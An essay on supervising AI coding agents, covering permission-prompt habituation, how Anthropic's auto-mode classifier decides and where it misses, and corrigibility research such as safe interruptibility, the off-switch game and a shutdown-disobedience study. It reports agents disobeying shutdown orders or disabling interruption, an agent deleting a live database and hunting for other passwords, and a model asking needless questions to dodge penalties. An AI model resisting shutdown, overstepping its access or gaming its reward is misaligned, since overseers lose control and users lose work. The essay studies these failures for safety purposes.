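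A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do programming work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

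The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition within the session could explain the drop, but not why they missed five in six near the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared much about a computer that wasn't theirs. The test also didn't measure false alarms, so a program that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

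Prompts can also fail when users get tired of them and turn them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

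### Habituation to warnings

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues distinguish it from habit because it involves no action. The person only stops noticing something that has not mattered before. A permission prompt can lead to both, since a user may stop noticing the text and press "yes" out of habit.

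Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during each session and across the week, and a night without warnings restored only part of it. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their mobile devices heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that such changes led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time. Changing a prompt's colour may get users to notice it, but it doesn't help them judge the command.

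But people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often they clicked through to the website anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
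| The browser cannot verify the connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning are almost always right. The third often results from a harmless error in the website's settings, and people overrode it most often. Permission prompts probably resemble the third kind, because most of them are for harmless commands.

The most common of Chrome's connection warnings, about an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the total, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. They clicked through 57% of the warnings about expired certificates, which made up 18% of the total. They also clicked through the most common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but they could not tell which warnings were false alarms, and ignoring a frequent false alarm may be sensible.

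Asking twice doesn't seem to help much. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet people got past Chrome's more often. Firefox required three clicks to get past a warning about an unverified connection, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as necessary.

Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning, giving it a prominent "Back to safety" button and hiding the link to proceed. SecurityWeek reports that the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a controlled experiment and from 37% to 62% after release, although they understood it little better than before. This design works because leaving a website rarely does harm. Steering people towards "no" would suit permission prompts less well, because it would mostly block commands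 the user wants.

The browser research also suggests that Anthropic's 13.6% may be too low for developers working on their own projects. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt discuss, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Anthropic's testers likewise had no files of their own to lose.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from one user message until it stops.

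Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes instead that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left 91% of turns uninterrupted.

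The data can't show whether the interruptions caught errors. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by reason, and in the largest group, 32%, users provided missing technical context or corrections, so that group mixes fixing errors with adding information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Nobody counted the errors that users failed to interrupt, and that count is needed to judge whether this kind of oversight works.

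The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have preferred to let it run from the start. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more corrections. New users approved more actions partly because the default settings required it. Nearly all of this work was programming, where people can test the result more easily than in law or medicine.

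Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. An agent also won't ask if it is wrongly confident, as PocketOS's agent apparently was.

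### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026.

1. The harness allows actions that only read information, along with those covered by a narrow rule the user has written. It sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later.
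3. A model called the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision about everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the user.

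The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent's explanations therefore can't affect its decisions, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier also can't distinguish a file name the agent looked up from one the agent made up.

The classifier's instructions treat anything the user has not authorised as forbidden. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else. It should also block an agent from searching for other passwords after an access error, as PocketOS's agent did.

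Anthropic tested the quick decision alone and then the full process.

| Test | Error | Quick decision alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

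Anthropic later strengthened the classifier using attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

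Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Setting aside time to review one important change is a different task from answering the 60th prompt of the afternoon. People caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment, but none of them did this kind of dedicated review, so the result doesn't show how well it works.

### When supervision is only apparent

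Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) agree that a prompt can provide only the appearance of supervision, but say a pause button can too. They argue that a user must know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to act in time to intervene usefully.

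Even on a small task, it is hard to see enough of what agents are doing. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read, probably longer than looking up the answer.

A user can also miss an error while watching the right output. At a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to compare the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by chance the result was close enough to pass. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A permission prompt would have done little to help, because the agent could make this mistake without running any command that looked dangerous.

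Passi and Singh therefore want developers to display a few signs that a user can interpret quickly. The same researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If the plot doesn't show this, something is wrong with the data. But the plot would still look normal if every label had shifted by one video frame, so a simple sign can also give false reassurance.

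They call monitoring an agent in real time "exceptionally difficult". The claim is plausible, but their fieldwork supports it only indirectly, because the laboratory ran its agents first and examined the records afterwards. Their stronger point is that if a company makes an employee approve an agent's actions without the time or information to judge them, the employee will take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing.

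The argument that routine approval is no safeguard has the better evidence, because Anthropic's experiment measured what people caught. No comparable experiment shows that people who monitor an agent catch more. Monitoring also means the user again has to stop a harmful action before the agent finishes it. That is reasonable for edits the user can undo, but not for a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

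### Predicting when users step in

A harness could save the user's attention by asking only when the user would probably want to intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, tried to predict when users would step in. They recorded 20 people, each doing 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause, correct or replace. People stepped in because the agent had made an error, got stuck or ignored a preference, or because the website was too complicated for it.

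Some people hardly ever stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some took turns with the agent throughout, and some made a short correction early and handed control back. Guo and colleagues trained models on the recordings, leaving out the people who never intervened. At each step, each model received the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and decided whether to ask the user or continue.

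The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the untrained models scored very low. The better model rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. A program that never asked the user anything would also have scored 85.3%, because people intervened in only about one step in seven.

Users intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps. The other published scores imply that the trained model asked at 16 steps, and that users had intervened at eight of those. It therefore missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and half of its questions were unnecessary. This is more useful than never asking, but too unreliable to protect anything important.

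Guo and colleagues then added trained models to a working agent. The 16 people who used it rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier version. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to versions, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

A more basic problem is that the model learns when people step in, which may not be when they should. If users have stopped reading prompts, their records will include dangerous actions that nobody interrupted, and a model trained on them will learn not to prompt for such actions. The model could still make an agent more pleasant to work with, but identifying dangerous actions requires a separate check.

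### Which actions deserve a prompt

Each unnecessary prompt makes the user less likely to read the next one, so the harness should ask for approval only when an action would be hard to undo and the user knows something that the harness can't access. The table applies this rule to some common cases.

| Action | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| Reading a file, or editing one that has a saved earlier version | Run it and keep a record |
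| Sending passwords to an outside website | Block it without asking |
| Sending an invoice for an order that may have changed | Compare it with the current order automatically |
| Deleting data when the request did not say exactly which | Ask the user |

Prompts would then be rare. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by many companies' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. If an agent made 250 calls and the harness asked only about the irreversible ones, the user would see about two prompts instead of 250. The estimate comes from a model that judged each call separately, and some calls are more dangerous than they look. The harness should therefore also ask when it's unclear whether an action is reversible, even though this adds prompts.

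Users could also approve a plan before the agent starts, since they evidently do reject plans. But that approval can't cover actions the agent improvises later. A plan for the task at PocketOS, for example, would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume.

Making prompts rarer won't be enough for people to catch every dangerous command, since Anthropic's testers missed most of them even early in a session. The prompt also has to state the consequences. A user learns very little from a request to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and numbers. The harness should look up what the volume holds and show that the deletion would remove the customers' live database and its backups.

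## What an agent learns from being stopped

When a user refuses a permission prompt, the harness blocks one command. The skill or memory file that led the agent to propose the command stays in place, so the agent may propose it again. Similarly, stopping a person's habitual action doesn't remove the habit.

### Stopped habits come back

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats press a lever for food pellets until pressing becomes a habit. The rats keep pressing even after experimenters teach them to associate the pellets with sickness. If pressing no longer produces pellets, they gradually stop, which psychologists call extinction.

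Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever out of habit in one box, then extinguished the habit in another. Back in the training box, the rats pressed the lever again, still out of habit. Pressing also returned in a third box, but there the rats pressed less if the pellets had made them ill, so the action had become goal-directed again. Extinguished responses can also return after a delay or after a few free pellets, and so can responses that experimenters have punished with electric shocks. Bouton concludes that extinction suppresses a response in a particular setting without erasing what the animal first learned.

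Treated behaviour returns in people too. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* examined 98 participants and found that challenging behaviour returned after about 25% of changes of person, setting or task, or about 40% by a looser criterion. Some of this behaviour may not have been habitual. An old response can also return because its replacement stops working. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) call this resurgence in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*.

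Suppose an agent has a monthly clean-up skill that names the wrong folder, and the user halts the agent on 1 March before it deletes anything. Halting the agent doesn't change the skill file, so unless someone edits it, the agent will probably try to delete the same folder on 1 April. Extinction, by contrast, at least weakens a response in the setting where the extinction took place.

The developer has an advantage over the rat's trainer, though, because a file can be corrected or deleted completely. The change has to reach every copy, including any notes in which the agent has recorded the old method. If the developer keeps the old skill as a fallback, the agent may also return to it when the new skill fails, which resembles resurgence.

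### How interruptions can bias training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it more often chooses actions that earn a high reward. If the training runs include interruptions, the model may learn from those too. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) writes that if people interrupt an agent, "it must not learn to avoid future interruptions".

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. If we ignore the time each job takes, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, less than staying in. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to neglect the more important job. A robot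 that could disable its off button might learn to do that instead.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and not as an event in its surroundings. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. When an interruption takes effect, another policy, such as "stop moving", takes over:

chance of an action = θI × (its chance under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

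Here I, a value between 0 and 1, specifies when to interrupt the agent, for example when an operator sends a signal. The factor θ limits how reliably the interruption takes effect. θ has to start below 1, because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation can't learn what to do there, but it must approach 1 over time.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt it and any policy it follows while interrupted, θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, can rise toward 1 on a schedule that still lets the agent learn to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The agent then has no learned reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

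The requirement on θ is awkward in practice because it makes the off button unreliable. One schedule that satisfies the conditions for simple agents is θ = 1 − 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. On this schedule, the button works about 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. Other schedules make the button more reliable but leave the agent less opportunity to explore. An unreliable button may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for an agent with access to a company's live database.

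### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation, they move the old estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

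The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. For the robot, suppose γ is 1 and only the next reward counts. Stepping outside itself earns nothing. The best action there is carrying a box, worth 1, so Q-learning values stepping outside at 1 even if a person then stops the robot. Sarsa uses what the robot actually does next. Half the time it carries a box and half the time it stands still for no reward, so Sarsa's estimate averages 0.5. The robot keeps going outside if trained with Q-learning but stays in if trained with Sarsa.

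Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under their assumptions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced.

The disadvantage of an agent learning as if it will never be interrupted again is that it doesn't prepare for interruptions. If an operator shuts a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down anything it is carrying by 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem and suggest that they may need a completely different solution.

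### Why this doesn't settle the matter for today's agents

The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of its data can't return to the earlier situation and try something else. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer specified the reward correctly, although people may want to interrupt an agent because its reward is wrong.

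"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This result counts against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption, though no computer could run the ideal agent.

The training method also differs, because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from the results of its own attempts. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies them, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so.

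Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving interrupted runs out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, suppose an agent takes a risky shortcut and a person stops it whenever the shortcut is about to cause damage. If the developer discards those runs, the remaining ones contain only harmless shortcuts, and the agent learns that the shortcut is safe.

Developers face a related choice when a training run reaches a time or length limit. They can give the unfinished run a score of zero, which teaches the model to avoid whatever it was doing, or ignore the run. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that scoring such runs as zero may introduce bias, but found that it made the model more economical without hurting its later progress. Ignoring them went badly in two other projects:

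- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), many of the good runs were long, so ignoring unfinished ones discarded most of the data and the model stopped improving. Raising the length limit solved the problem.
- In *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained programming agents, rewards fell continuously until training collapsed, although an earlier project had found that the same method made training more stable.

These results show that both ways of handling an unfinished run affect what the model learns. They don't show that models learn to evade people, because a fixed limit is different from a person's order to stop.

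An agent can also learn to stop too easily. Cursor, whose programming agent deleted PocketOS's database, trains its model Composer partly on feedback from real use. According to Cursor's *real time rl for composer*, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A user might have mistaken the extra questions for caution, but Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

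### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a reason for an agent to avoid its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a reason for the agent to keep it. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

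Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Being switched off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring to an overseer who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because the overseer blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could either help or harm.

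Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring loses its advantage at e = 0.4, where it is also worth 2. More generally, suppose the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5. Deferring then beats acting only while e is less than 1 − p, meaning the overseer is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

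| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Overseer's error rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

A confident robot therefore has little reason to accept correction from a fallible person, and sometimes it is right not to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

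The kind of error the overseer makes also matters. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an overseer like them approved every good action, deferring would be worth about 2.5, still slightly more than acting at once. Such an overseer would prevent very little harm, but the robot would have no reason to avoid the prompt unless the overseer also blocked more than about 9% of good actions.

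Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people rarely err when a lot is at stake. Anthropic's experiment makes that assumption look optimistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops it and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

A less certain robot would have more reason to defer, but it would also be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. An agent that was unsure about everything would keep asking for approval, and its user might soon approve requests without reading them.

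The game also gives the robot no other way to learn what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide whether to take it.

### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the argument depends on the robot having the right beliefs. In Carey's example, an AI system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's actual value and tells the system what to do. But in 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the person says.

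This goes badly in 5% of cases and loses 2.5 on average, more than the person can gain in all the other cases together. A shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that continuing will turn out better. It assigns no uncertainty to the formula that contains the error, so it doesn't treat the order as evidence of a fault.

If the programmers make the system shut down on command regardless of its calculations, the person can expect to gain 0.9. But the person can again expect a loss if the system can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and a system that has no incentive to remove or bypass it. Stop controls in the harness provide the module, but if the agent has permission to change the harness, they don't ensure that it has no incentive to remove or bypass them.

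### Corrigibility

Carey's objection builds on *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates being changed or switched off and doesn't deceive its programmers. If its off switch breaks, it repairs the switch or at least reports the problem. It also makes sure that any new system it builds can be switched off.

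Before the off-switch game appeared, Soares and colleagues argued that uncertainty about the goal isn't enough to make a system accept being stopped. They imagine a system that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it never doubts that satisfaction is the right goal.

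Rewarding the system for shutting down is also difficult. If the reward is too small, the system has an incentive to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too large, the system has an incentive to get them to press it. An approach called utility indifference sets the reward to match what the system would have expected to receive if nobody had pressed the button. Soares and colleagues found two faults in their version of this approach.

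1. The system won't accept even a tiny cost to keep other machinery under control. If it writes software for construction machines, it has no reason to make them obey the stop button. OpenClaw's background commands, which can keep running after a user stops the agent, are a simple example of the same gap.
2. The system may press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. It could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the matching reward rises to 10, and the system prefers to build the arm.

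Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that arguments of this kind often leave out the information an agent gets from a request to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. It may be hard to design an agent that always does what people want, but it doesn't follow that an agent that falls short would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

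This is a good reply to the claim that capable agents with almost any goal will resist shutdown. It doesn't answer Carey's case, in which a faulty system receives the request but misreads its importance. It also helps less with ordinary errors, where the user may have time to write only "stop" and the agent may have strong evidence that its plan is correct.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) considers another reply, that training can select for agents that defer to people, whether or not deferring follows from their other goals. The remaining question is whether these agents also defer in situations unlike those in training.

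Thornley, Cullen and colleagues propose training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so they gain nothing by delaying a shutdown. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful when continuing would be worthwhile. In small simulated games, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a longer one, even if the longer one offers far more reward. Being less useful may be acceptable for an agent that could do serious damage, but it is harder to justify for one that sorts photographs.

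### Habits have nothing to lose

Bouton recalls driving to the laboratory, realising that it was Sunday and that he had meant to go to the grocery store, and going there instead. His habit had no aim that the change of route could frustrate. A habit can be hard to notice and can return later, but it doesn't lead a driver to prevent himself from being stopped, for example by disabling the brakes.

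A trained agent may act as if it had such an aim, because its training rewarded finished tasks and a stop order prevents it from finishing. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) found that all seven recent models tested disobeyed some orders to shut down, although the overall rate of disobedience was only 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the kind of task. Disobedience alone doesn't reveal the cause, since an agent could also continue because it doubts the order or is repeating its previous steps.

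A better sign is whether the agent does anything to make a stop less likely. In a simple test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an agent crossing a grid has a 50% chance of being halted at one square, but can first step on a button that disables the interruption. An agent that had learned to maximise its reward would press the button even if it had no fear of being switched off, while one that merely repeated a familiar route would have no reason to seek it out.
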